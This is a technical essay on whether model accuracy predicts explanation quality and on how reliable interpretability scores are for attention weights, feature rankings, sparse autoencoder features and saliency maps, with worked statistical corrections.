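Attention weights were usually broadly right, but on most tasks a noticeable minority of runs had poor attention scores, and accuracy rarely helped identify them. Suppose a developer trains ten networks and keeps the most accurate, which will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in accuracy. If the correlation between accuracy and attention score is 0.65, that network's attention score should be about one standard deviation above average. If the correlation is 0.04, it should be only 0.06 standard deviations above average.

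Networks don't need selective attention to reach perfect accuracy in these tasks. In the simplest task, about half the items in a positive bag are important, so even a plain average of all 250 items is quite different from the average of a negative bag. Many of the poorly scoring networks spread their attention almost evenly over most items.

Haab and colleagues recommend averaging the attention weights of several networks instead of picking one by accuracy. When they combined 20 networks from different configurations, the share of poor scores fell from 69.3% to 15.3% on the Gaussian AND task and to zero on seven of the nine tasks.

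### When every model scores 100%

On the simplest task with Gaussian data, every run of the top configurations reached 100% validation accuracy, but their attention scores still varied by up to 0.74 within one configuration. This is a *ceiling effect*, where the test is too easy for accuracy to show any remaining differences between the networks.

When every run has the same accuracy, the correlation is undefined, because its formula divides by the standard deviation of accuracy, which is zero. The researchers entered 0 because accuracy then carries no information about the attention score. That is reasonable for a developer who has only these accuracies to go by. But anyone studying how accuracy relates to explanation quality should treat the two zeros in the table as missing values and leave them out when averaging the nine correlations. A finer measure of performance, such as the probability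 a network gives to the correct label, might still have separated the runs.

Accuracy is unreliable even when it is only close to its ceiling. A network that classifies 99% of bags correctly in the long run will make about 10 errors on 1,000 validation bags, give or take 3. If most runs of a configuration are about that good, much of the difference between their accuracies is luck. The attention scores don't have this problem, because even within a single bag with 125 important items, uninformative weights would score 0.5 with a standard error of only 0.037.

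The other correlations near zero are fairly precise. Each average covers 500 runs, so chance variation alone would give it a standard error of about 0.045. The interval for the cells AND task is therefore about −0.02 to 0.16. The average of 0.12 for the digits XOR task, however, combines configurations with different true correlations. With 100 runs each, five configurations with the same true correlation should differ by about 0.10, but these differ by 0.24. Accuracy was probably a useful guide for some of the configurations and not for others.

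### Estimating the correlation over a wider range

By keeping only five configurations out of hundreds, the researchers also discarded nearly all the less accurate networks. The range-restriction formula used earlier for the six vision transformers estimates what the correlation would have been without such a selection. It assumes that the attention score Y depends on accuracy X along a straight line, with the same amount of scatter everywhere:

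Y = a + b × X + scatter

If accuracy has a standard deviation of s and the scatter has one of e, the correlation r satisfies

r / √(1 − r²) = b × s / e

Selecting on accuracy changes s but leaves b and e alone. If the standard deviation of accuracy is u times larger in the full set of networks, the right-hand side is u times larger too. Solving for the correlation R in the full set gives

**R = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)**

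For the digits XOR task, r is 0.12. If accuracy varied three times as much across all the configurations, the correlation would be

0.36 / √(1 − 0.0144 + 0.1296) = 0.34

The factor of three is only an illustration, since the paper doesn't report the spread of accuracy in the full grid. The formula also widens the uncertainty. For a correlation of 0.12 across 100 runs, the interval of −0.08 to 0.31 becomes −0.23 to 0.70. An observed correlation of zero stays zero whatever u is. If every accuracy is identical, u is infinite and the formula can't be used.

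The assumption of equal scatter looks doubtful here. On several tasks, only the most accurate runs reached the highest attention scores, but many equally accurate runs had low ones, so the scatter is larger at the top of the accuracy range. If the line has the same slope throughout, the formula understates the correlation in the full set. The slope may also change, in which case the result could be wrong in either direction.

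Noise in the accuracy scores is also a problem, because it makes accuracy less reliable over a narrow range. Suppose accuracy has a reliability of 0.5 among the selected runs and the attention score is noise-free. The observed correlation of 0.12 then implies a correlation of 0.12 / √0.5 = 0.17 with true accuracy. If the observed spread is three times larger in the full set while the noise stays the same, the true spread is √((9 − 0.5) / 0.5) = 4.1 times larger. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.58 instead of 0.34.

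The formula applies only if researchers selected models by accuracy itself. It would be wrong if they had kept the networks with the most sensible-looking attention, or if the wider set included designs with a different relationship between accuracy and attention. The correlations in the table compare reruns of one configuration, so they can't show whether more accurate configurations have better attention.

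None of this matters to a developer who has already chosen a good configuration and is deciding which rerun to keep. The narrow range is the right one for that decision, so the uncorrected correlation is the relevant figure.

### How stable feature rankings are

For tables of data, such as patient records, the most common explanation ranks the features by how much they influence the model's predictions. There is usually no known correct ranking to compare it with, so Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, measured stability, meaning how similar the rankings are when the model is trained on different random parts of the data.

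They used 13 datasets for classification and 13 for regression (predicting a number), on subjects ranging from frog calls to house prices. For each dataset, they drew a random 70% of the rows, trained the models, and ranked the features, repeating this 100 times. Their main analysis compares 13 ranking methods. Some read a feature's importance directly from the model, for example from a linear model's coefficients. Others infer it from the model's predictions. *Permutation importance* shuffles a feature's values and measures how much the predictions worsen, while *Shapley values* divide each prediction among the features according to their average contribution.

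The study compares two rankings by their average overlap. For each depth d from 1 to 10, it takes the share of features that the two top-d lists have in common, and it averages the ten shares. With only three depths, the rankings "weight, age, income" and "age, weight, height" share none of the top one, both of the top two, and two of the top three, so their overlap is (0 + 1 + 0.67) / 3 = 0.56. A method's stability is the mean of this overlap between its rankings over pairs of training samples. Its accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the remaining 30% of rows or, for regression, a number that falls from 1 toward 0 as the error grows.

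Within each dataset, Gan and colleagues then fitted a line relating the accuracy of the 13 methods to their stability. After correction for multiple tests, the slope was significant in two of the classification datasets and two of the regression datasets. They also fitted a line for each method across datasets, and none of those slopes was significant. They conclude in the abstract that there is "no association" between accuracy and stability.

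### Why the tests could easily miss an association

The lines across datasets have at most 13 points each. Here the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-values, up to a maximum of 1, instead of lowering the threshold. A correlation of 0.5 over 13 points has a p-value of 0.08, which becomes 1 if there are 13 tests, so the paper's corrected p-values of 1 could come from fairly strong correlations. In regression, all the fitted lines sloped upward. They aren't 13 independent results because they share datasets, but the pattern is a reason to look for a positive association with more data.

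Some of the variation in stability also comes from differences in the number of features between datasets. Two random rankings of p features have an expected average overlap of 5.5 / p over depths 1 to 10, which is 0.34 for a dry bean dataset with 16 features and less than 0.001 for a tumor dataset with 13,244.

Within each dataset, the 13 methods are based on only six predictive models. Four of the methods explain the same type of neural network, three explain the same type of linear model, and three explain random forests (averages of many decision trees). Methods that share a model have the same accuracy, so each dataset has only about six different accuracies. Any correlation with them is therefore about as imprecise as the correlations across the six vision transformers.

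Accuracy also varied little within most datasets. On three of the classification datasets, every method's accuracy was above 90%. One of the significant slopes comes from a regression dataset about vitamin production in bacteria, where the neural network failed almost completely and its rankings were almost completely unstable. The researchers treat this result as a special case, and it is weak evidence because one failed model supplies four of the points. But it does show a significant slope appearing where accuracy varied a lot.

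Liu and Udell (2020), in *Impact of Accuracy on Model Interpretations*, varied accuracy by training models on smaller and smaller parts of 25 datasets, with 200 random samples at each size. They sorted the results into low, medium and high accuracy. The stability of the feature rankings and the probability of obtaining the most common top three features both rose with accuracy.

A small training sample lowers both accuracy and ranking stability, so this doesn't prove that accuracy makes rankings stable. It is also consistent with the 2025 study. A developer has good reason to distrust the feature ranking of an inaccurate model trained on too little data, but may learn little about rankings by comparing the accuracies of several models trained on the same full dataset.

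### Stable rankings can be wrong

Stability is a form of reliability, with each training sample as a replicate. The 2025 study therefore tested whether more accurate models have more repeatable rankings, not whether their rankings are more correct. A method that always listed the features alphabetically would be perfectly stable, even though the order would be unrelated to their importance.

Gan and colleagues give a real example from their analysis of clustering, in which an algorithm sorts data into groups without seeing any labels. On measurements from a genus of stingless bees, one algorithm's groupings agreed with each other at 0.993 across random samples, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Their agreement with the true species was only 0.472, so the algorithm made nearly the same mistakes every time. The 0.993 is also somewhat inflated, because each sample contained 70%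 of the data and any two samples shared about 70% of their rows.

Feature rankings can differ between models and still be correct for each one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) describes 50 models trained on the same breast cancer data. Two measures of the size of cell nuclei, perimeter and area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the ranking flipped in 48% of comparisons. Because the two measures carry nearly the same information, one model may rely more on perimeter and another on area. The flips count as noise if the ranking is supposed to show what matters in tumors, but not if it is supposed to show what one particular model uses.

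The apparent link with accuracy can reverse depending on how stability is measured. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, trained six kinds of model to predict whether medical supplies would travel by air, and retrained each 20 times to see how much its feature rankings changed. Two models built from many decision trees were the most accurate, at about 87%, and had the most stable top five features. Over all 47 features, however, a linear model with 84% accuracy was the most stable. Its average rank correlation between retrainings was 0.92, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for the tree models. Most of the 47 features hardly matter, and the tree models ranked those almost at random. The top-five measure is more relevant to someone who reads only the top of the list, but six models are too few to show that top-five stability rises with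 accuracy in general.

### One bad example or a correlation of zero

Showing that some accurate models have poor explanations takes different evidence from showing that accuracy and explanation quality are unrelated. A single example can establish the first claim if the researchers measured both accuracy and explanation quality well and the explanation score is valid. They can study only accurate models, since the claim is about those. The second claim needs reliable scores and a sample that has enough independent models and covers the whole range of accuracy.

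The attention study establishes the first claim beyond reasonable doubt. Among the most accurate tenth of runs for one digits XOR configuration, the highest and lowest attention scores were 0.83 apart. No score can exceed 1, so at least one of these networks scored 0.17 or less, which means its weights consistently favored the unimportant items. The study ran each configuration 100 times, so it also shows how often such failures happen on its tasks, which is more useful to a developer than knowing that they exist. It doesn't establish that accuracy and attention quality are unrelated, and the Gaussian AND and XOR results are evidence against that.

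*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (Harvey, Loevlie and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar example with 21,744 real brain CT scans, in which every slice was labeled as showing bleeding or not. Three attention-based networks detected bleeding in whole scans with AUCs from 0.919 to 0.925, but their attention weights picked out the slices with bleeding with AUCs of only 0.736 to 0.831. A rule that ignores the image and always favors the middle slices scored 0.850, though the best network matched it on another measure. A network that simply averages all slices classified the scans with an AUC of 0.920, so learned attention was not necessary for accuracy here either. Because the three attention-based networks were almost equally accurate, we can't tell from them how accuracy and attention quality are related.

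Li and Su (2026), in *GCE-MIL*, report a failure of attention on microscope slides. They measured classification performance with macro-F1 and averaged the results over nine network designs and nine datasets. When they kept only the patches with the largest attention weights, macro-F1 fell by 0.078. When they removed those patches instead, it changed by only 0.033. The first result shows that the top patches leave out some of the evidence. The second is harder to interpret, because slides often contain the same evidence several times, so the network could still make the prediction without patches that attention had correctly identified. In one dataset, 73% of the slides had at least two separate sets of patches that were each enough for the prediction.

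When two models make the same predictions, accuracy can't help choose between their explanations. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared the feature rankings of such pairs on 24 datasets. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. Disagreement was much more common between different types of model, such as linear and tree-based ones, than within a type. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine the explanation, but both explanations may still be good, since two models can reach the same answers in different ways.

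Other examples don't hold up as well. Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, trained models to predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 253 records with 83 features. They report that models with an AUC above 0.99 can produce uninformative explanations. Their main evidence is a fidelity score, which they calculate by replacing the k most important features with average values and comparing the predictions:

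fidelity = 1 − |original prediction − new prediction| / original prediction

By the formula, a fidelity score near 1 means that removing the features barely changes the prediction, but the paper describes it as a sign of a noticeable shift. If the prediction falls from 0.9 to 0.3, fidelity is 0.33, and if it doesn't change, fidelity is 1.

The paper calls its result for XGBoost, a model built from decision trees, uninformative. Fidelity was 0.620 after removing either the top 3 features or the top 82. According to the formula, removing three features changed the predictions by 38% on average, and removing 79 more had no further effect. This is what we would expect if the model relied almost entirely on three features and the explanation had found them. The explanation that the paper praises, for a neural network, looks worse because removing its top three features changed the predictions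 by only 1.6%, compared with 27% for the top 82.

As further evidence, the paper reports that for some records, SHAP gave every feature in the XGBoost model an importance of zero. SHAP computes Shapley values, which add up to the difference between a prediction and the model's average prediction, so all zeros would mean that the prediction was the same as the average. The zeros could come from a numerical problem or from which malnutrition level the software was explaining, but the paper doesn't report enough detail to tell.

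## Automated explanation scores for sparse autoencoder features

An SAE can have tens of thousands of features for one layer of a language model, too many for people to judge, so researchers use language models to describe the features and test the descriptions. One model, the explainer, reads texts in which a feature is strongly active and writes a short description, such as "algebraic equations". Another model, the scorer, uses the description to predict how the feature responds to a set of texts. The feature's score is higher when these predictions are more accurate.

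Researchers often use these scores to argue that one SAE has clearer features than another. They have also found that the scores are only weakly related to how useful an SAE is in practice. The meaning of that result depends on how repeatable the scores are, and scores for single features are often barely repeatable.

### Four ways to test a description

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben and colleagues studied four scores:

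- *Simulation*: the scorer predicts how active the feature is, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity, so 0 is chance level.
- *Detection*: the scorer sorts texts into those that activate the feature and those that don't. The score is an AUC, so 0.5 is chance level.
- *Fuzzing*: each text has some words marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked words fit the description. This score is also an AUC.
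- *Purity*: the scorer rates whether each text expresses the described concept. The score is high if the texts that express it are also the ones that activate the feature most.

Purity uses average precision. For example, if researchers rank four texts by how strongly they activate the feature, and only the first and third express the concept, then the share of texts that express it is 1 of 1 through the first text and 2 of 3 through the third. The score is the average of 1 and 0.67, or 0.83.

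Detection scores are coarse. Because the scorer only answers yes or no, the AUC is the average of the share of activating texts it recognizes and the share of other texts it rejects. If it recognizes 3 of 10 activating texts and rejects all 10 others, the score is (0.3 + 1) / 2 = 0.65. With 10 texts of each kind, changing one answer changes the score by 0.05.

### New wording and new examples

Van der Ben and colleagues scored SAE features from two language models, Pythia-160M and the much larger Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one part of the pipeline at a time:

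- the text collection, or corpus: the Pile (the mixed text on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (web text), Wikipedia or computer code
- the draw of examples: five random draws of ten texts from the 100 that activate a feature most
- the explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini
- the wording: the original description or one of three paraphrases

The scorer was always Gemini Flash. The table gives the ICC (the estimated reliability of a single score) for Pythia-160M before the slash and for Apertus-8B after it.

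| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its simulation and detection scores if the test texts stay the same, but drawing new examples removes nearly all the agreement between scores. For one feature of Pythia-160M, the explainer gave almost the same description in all five draws, algebraic equations and variable assignments, but the simulation scores were 0.25, 0.73, 0.50, −0.01 and −0.18. The researchers conclude that the noise comes from the test texts and not from changes in the descriptions. Checking that descriptions agree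 therefore can't replace repeating the scoring.

Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which could have raised the ICCs for new wording. When GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICCs for Pythia-160M were similar for simulation (0.80) and detection (0.87), but the ICC for purity fell from 0.65 to 0.46.

Changing the scoring model seems to matter less than changing the texts. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train SAEs, reports that scores from GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 correlated at 0.81 to 0.94.

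Which reliability to use depends on the claim. Calling a feature easy to describe doesn't normally mean that it is easy to describe on ten particular texts. By Li and Ni's rule, the draw of examples is then a replicate, so the relevant reliabilities for detection are 0.18 and 0.07, not 0.82 and 0.93. In the experiment with new draws, detection scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.05 across features, so a typical feature's score differed from the average by about as much as judging one text differently would change it.

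Fuzzing is unreliable even when only the wording changes. Its average scores were between 0.51 and 0.57, so there was little signal above chance. The test can also contain clues unrelated to the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined 1,001 stored fuzzing runs from Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. A simple rule that ignored the descriptions reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correctly and incorrectly marked texts) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the runs. A good fuzzing score is therefore weak evidence of a good description, although the paper does not show that published rankings of features are wrong.

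### A shift in all the scores at once

The negative ICCs for simulation partly reflect something other than disagreement about features. The average simulation score changed a lot from draw to draw, in almost the same way for both language models:

| Draw | Pythia-160M | Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 5 | −0.12 | −0.13 |

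With 239 features, chance differences between texts should move the Pythia-160M average by only about 0.02. The two models also have different SAEs and features, so the cause is probably something that both experiments shared in each draw. It could be a random seed that set the order in which the scorer received the texts, but the paper doesn't identify a cause.

Like a lenient grader who scores every feature, such a shift lowers the one-way ICC without affecting correlations within a single draw. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to remove it approximately. Let s² be the average variance of the scores within a draw, d² the variance of the draw averages and K the number of draws. If every feature has a score from every draw, then

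real variance between features = [d² + ICC × (K × s² + (K − 1) × d²)] / K

For simulation on Pythia-160M, s² is 0.072, d² is 0.057 and the ICC is −0.021, which gives a real variance of 0.009 and, after dividing by s², a reliability of 0.12. The same calculation gives 0.04 for simulation on Apertus-8B, and 0.12 and 0.01 for purity on the two models. Simulation scores therefore contain a little information about which features are easier to describe, but far less than one would infer from the ICCs for new wording. Average detection scores hardly changed between draws, so the detection values of 0.18 and 0.07 don't need this adjustment.

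### When disagreement between corpora is real

Agreement between corpora may also be low because some features are easier to describe from one kind of text than another. For example, a feature that responds to programming syntax may be easy to describe from computer code but hard to describe from Wikipedia. If a paper specifies which kind of text it used, the corpus is a protocol in Li and Ni's sense rather than a replicate.

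One Pythia-160M feature got a description about bacteria and infections on the Pile and one about computer viruses on code. Both descriptions seem right, and the feature's simulation scores were similar (0.87 and 0.79). The descriptions of one Apertus-8B feature ranged from headings to passive sentences to assembly code, with no obvious common concept.

Van der Ben and colleagues argue that specialization can't explain all the disagreement, because scores also agreed poorly between the Pile and C4, which are both general text. This is plausible, but changing the corpus also changes the examples, so any comparison between corpora includes noise from using different texts. Separating that noise from the effect of the corpus itself would require several samples from each corpus.

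On Apertus-8B, detection scores agreed better between two corpora, the Pile and C4 (0.41), than between draws from a single corpus (0.07). The two experiments used different features and chose examples differently. Scores also varied less across features in the single-corpus experiment, with a standard deviation of 0.05 compared with about 0.14 on the Pile and C4. A narrower range of scores lowers reliability, so the 0.07 applies only to that experiment's features and its way of choosing texts.

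### What this does to correlations across features

Suppose a team correlates detection scores with how useful each feature is, and the true correlation is 0.5. With a reliability of 0.18 and a perfect measure of usefulness, the expected observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.18 = 0.21. The team would need about 170 independent features for an 80% chance of a significant result. With a reliability of 0.07, the expected correlation falls to 0.13, and the team would need about 440 features.

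Averaging over several draws helps. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a score with a reliability of 0.18 needs

K = 0.75 × (1 − 0.18) / (0.18 × (1 − 0.75)) = 13.7

or 14 draws to reach 0.75. A score with a reliability of 0.07 needs about 40. For simulation, the adjusted values of 0.12 and 0.04 imply 22 and 72 draws.

If the estimated reliability of the scores is zero or negative, disattenuation is impossible, and the gated correction would leave the correlation unchanged. A null correlation based on such scores is not evidence about the features, no matter how many the team has scored.

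The noise also affects anyone who picks the most interpretable features to study. Van der Ben and colleagues compared lists of the ten highest-scoring features, dividing their overlap by the overlap expected for random lists. For detection on Pythia-160M, this ratio was 43 (about nine shared features out of ten) when only the wording changed and 2.1 (about one) after a new draw. For simulation, lists from different draws overlapped no more than random ones. Fuzzing did somewhat better, with ratios of 6.2 and 4.5 on the two models, but that is still only two or three shared features.

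The researchers recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and not relying on the results if the ICC is below 0.5 or the overlap is less than twice what chance would produce.

### From single features to whole SAEs

Comparisons between SAEs average scores over many features, which cancels much of this noise. Van der Ben and colleagues still warn that differences between pipelines can obscure differences between SAEs. They compared three SAE designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and a standard one) and estimated how much each source contributes to the variance in the scores. The percentages are again for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

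| Source | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw of examples | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| SAE design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The main text gives slightly different figures, such as 59% instead of 50% for draws in simulation on Pythia-160M, but the conclusion is the same.

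The table makes SAE design look less important than it may be. For detection on Pythia-160M, averages ranged from 0.655 to 0.688 across the four corpora and from 0.657 to 0.678 across the three designs. These ranges are similar, yet in the table the corpus accounts for 60% of the variance and the design for 1%. The corpus figure must therefore include changes in individual features' scores that largely cancel in an average. The design figure can't include them, because different SAEs have no matching features to compare. The percentages are a good reason to distrust the scores of single features, but they don't show how reliable comparisons between SAE averages are.

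Those averages can still be misleading. On Apertus-8B, the BatchTopK SAE had an average detection score of 0.70 and the other two designs had 0.62, a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. But in the experiment that compared explainers, the same BatchTopK SAE averaged only 0.62, apparently with the same corpus and explainer. Scores also varied much less between features in that experiment, so the two experiments probably included different kinds of features. Differences in the features included could also explain the gap between the designs.

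Chanin (2026) measured the noise in SAEs' average scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He scored four published SAEs five times each, using a test similar to detection and 1,000 random features per run. Each SAE's average had a standard deviation of only 0.003 to 0.004 across runs. For the SAE he analyzed in most detail, two single-run scores would have to differ by at least 0.016 to be clearly different.

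The score can be precise enough to compare very different SAEs yet nearly useless for choosing between small variations of one design. Among four SAEs that differed a lot in design and sparsity, the spread in scores between SAEs was 1.8 times the fluctuation during training. This corresponds to a reliability of roughly 1.8² / (1.8² + 1) = 0.76, not counting differences between training runs. Among four similar SAEs that Chanin trained three times each, the choice of SAE accounted for only 16% of the variance in scores.

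Chanin's figures also give a rough estimate of how reliable single-feature scores are. When he scored the same 1,000 features in every run, which removes the chance differences from sampling features, the variance between runs fell by about half, averaged over the four SAEs. That implies a single-feature reliability of about 0.5, much higher than van der Ben and colleagues found for detection. But with so few runs, the true value could be anywhere from zero to about 0.8, and Chanin may not have varied the test texts as much.

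### Interpretability and steering

Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, the best-known comparison of interpretability with usefulness. They trained one for each combination of five designs, six levels of sparsity and three language models: Gemma-2-2B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-2-9B.

To measure interpretability, a scorer used each feature's description to predict which of 14 short texts would activate the feature. Ten of the texts were chosen at random, and most features are inactive in most texts, so a scorer that always predicted no activity would be right about 10 times out of 14, a score of about 0.71. Only scores well above that indicate a useful description.

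To measure usefulness, the researchers steered the language model by adding a feature's direction to its internal activations while it answered an instruction. A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the described concept (C), followed the instruction (I) and was fluent (F). The steering score is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. For each feature, the researchers chose the best of six steering strengths on five instructions and calculated the score on five others.

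Across the 90 SAEs, interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Kendall's coefficient is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs.

Wang and colleagues call this relation relatively weak, but Kendall coefficients are usually smaller than ordinary correlations. If both scores follow bell curves, the equivalent is

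r = sin(π × 0.298 / 2) = 0.45

with an interval from about 0.25 to 0.61. This is a moderate correlation and clearly not a null.

Part of it may come from sparsity. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, the average Kendall correlation was 0.17, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.36. It was 0.54 for the sparsest SAEs, which use about 50 features at a time, and slightly negative for the two least sparse groups. Each group has only 15 SAEs, so the trend is uncertain. (The intervals that the paper lists for these groups are centered on zero. They show the range expected if there were no relation and are not confidence intervals.)

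### What happened after feature selection

Most features are poor at steering. The average steering score was between 0.13 and 0.17 for the three language models, which would mean only about one answer in ten succeeded if every successful answer scored 1.5. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for the features that steer best. They amplified each feature tenfold, measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next word, and kept the features with the largest changes. The average steering scores for these features were higher, at 0.33, 0.40 and 0.29.

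They then report that the correlation with interpretability "vanishes", with a Kendall coefficient of −0.069 and an interval from −0.20 to 0.07. They interpret this as a widening gap between interpretability and usefulness among the features that steer best.

That interpretation doesn't follow, because the second correlation uses a different measure of usefulness. It relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage gain over its steering score before selection, not to its score after selection. Suppose selection raises SAE A's score from 0.10 to 0.25 and the more interpretable SAE B's from 0.20 to 0.40. B steers better both before and after selection, but A has the larger gain, 150% compared with 100%.

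Taking logarithms, which doesn't affect a rank correlation, makes the problem clearer:

log(1 + gain) = log(score after selection) − log(score before selection)

If interpretability has the same covariance with the steering scores before and after selection, its covariance with the gain, which is the difference between those scores, is zero. We would therefore expect a near-zero correlation between interpretability and the gain if selection had left the relation between interpretability and steering unchanged.

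The interpretability score was also still averaged over 100 features of each SAE, not just the selected ones, so the result can't show whether the best steering features are hard to understand. The selected sets could contain only a few features, and the researchers kept whichever set steered best for each SAE. Both choices make the steering scores after selection noisier, and the second also inflates them. A better test would correlate the interpretability of the selected features with their steering scores on new instructions.

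### How much of the weak relation could be noise

Correcting the correlation of 0.45 for noise requires the reliability of SAE averages, because each data point is an SAE. Using the reliability of 0.18 for single features would give an impossible correlation of 0.45 / √0.18 = 1.06, even if the steering score were perfectly reliable.

No published figure gives the noise in the 90 SAEs' average scores, but Chanin's measurements allow a rough estimate. His averages over 1,000 features had a standard deviation of about 0.004. Wang and colleagues scored 1,000 features per SAE but used the average of only 100, which increases the noise by a factor of √10, to about 0.013. The last two columns of the next table give the corrected correlation for different amounts of real variation between SAEs.

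| Standard deviation of true SAE scores | Reliability | With noise-free steering scores | With steering reliability of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.73 | above 1 |

Noise in the interpretability score alone would greatly weaken the observed correlation only if the SAEs were very similar, which seems unlikely for five designs with between 50 and 820 active features. Noise in the steering score could matter more. For example, if 10 of 100 features steer well and score 1.5 while the rest score zero, the average is 0.15 with a standard error of 0.045. The paper doesn't report the reliability of either score, so the true correlation could be strong, but the results don't establish that it is.

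Errors shared by the two scores could instead make the observed correlation too high. The judge used the same descriptions to decide whether the steered answers contained the concept, so a bad description would lower a feature's interpretability score and also make the feature seem to steer badly, even if it reliably produced some other concept. Both scores also came from the same 100 features, so an unusually good sample could raise both. Dividing by the reliabilities would exaggerate the effect of these errors.

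The figures from Chanin and from van der Ben and colleagues come from different SAEs and scoring settings than the ones Wang and colleagues used, so we can't use them to determine how large the correction should be. Wang and colleagues could reduce the uncertainty without training new SAEs. Averaging all 1,000 interpretability scores would remove most of the sampling noise, and scoring steering on a separate set of features with new descriptions would remove much of the shared error.

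### Proxy scores and practical tasks

Wang and colleagues took their interpretability test from *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used collection of tests for SAEs. The benchmark also measures how accurately an SAE reconstructs a model's activations and how well its features work in tasks such as detecting concepts or removing a bias. Van der Ben and colleagues say the main lesson of *SAEBench* is that no single score can replace the others. SAEs that better balance accurate reconstruction with few active features don't necessarily have clearer features.

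Some of this disagreement between scores may come from noise or range restriction. When Chanin compared four very different SAEs, the tests' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for four similar SAEs. Both figures are imprecise because each comparison included only four SAEs, but we would expect the correlation to drop when the real differences between SAEs are small.

The practical tests can also be invalid. One of them, targeted probe perturbation, checks whether removing a few features disrupts the detection of one concept without affecting related ones. Chanin tested it on artificial data with known correct features and found that, at the standard setting, its correlation with the SAEs' true quality was −0.03. When the test removed 50 or more features, SAEs trained on a real language model scored worse the longer they trained. A lack of correlation with this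 test would therefore be no reason to doubt an interpretability score.

The interpretability score can miss errors in the directions used for steering. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder gives each feature the direction in the model's activations that steering uses. When Chanin randomly reassigned these directions among the features of one SAE, its interpretability score stayed at 0.790. On a test of whether features can change one fact about something without changing others, the SAE's score fell from 0.697 to 0.290, the same level as an SAE with random weights.

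Training normally keeps the encoder and decoder matched, so real SAEs don't differ as drastically as this. But some factors that determine how well an SAE steers can't affect its interpretability score. More draws, more features and better scorers would make the score more reliable, but its correlation with steering could still be well below 1.

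## Saliency-map scores, model accuracy and usefulness to people

Chanin's test with reassigned decoder directions showed that an interpretability score can be precise without measuring the property a user needs. Scores for saliency maps have the same weakness. A *saliency map* is a heatmap that shows how much each pixel of an image contributed to a classifier's output. A doctor could use one to check whether a tumor-detection network relies on the tumor or on a label in the corner of the scan.

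Different methods often produce different maps for the same image, so researchers score the maps to decide which to trust. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of 362 sources, counts more than 400 scores for all kinds of explanations. The most popular scores for saliency maps either compare the map with a region that people have marked or measure how the model's output changes when researchers remove the highlighted pixels.

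### Overlap and removal

*Overlap scores* are higher for maps that highlight the object in the picture. In the pointing game, a map passes if its brightest point lies inside a box that people drew around the object. *Intersection over union* divides the area the highlighted region and the box share by the total area they cover together. If a highlighted region of 100 pixels shares 50 pixels with a box of 200, the score is 50 / 250 = 0.2.

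*Removal scores*, usually known as faithfulness or fidelity scores, test the map against the model. Researchers replace the pixels with a neutral color, starting with the ones that the map marks as most important, and record the model's confidence after each of L steps:

score = sum of (original confidence − confidence after step k) / (L + 1)

If the confidence starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.40. If another map's pixels lower the confidence only to 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, that map scores 0.15, because its pixels affect the model's output less.

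The two kinds of score can differ for a good map. Suppose a network distinguishes huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. If a map highlights the snow, it correctly shows what the network uses and should get a high removal score, but it will get a low overlap score.

### How to tell what a score measures

Researchers can't check either kind of score directly, because nobody knows exactly which pixels a large network relies on. Psychologists have the same difficulty with properties such as anxiety. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) argues that when no single outside measure defines a property, the evidence has to come from a pattern of correlations.

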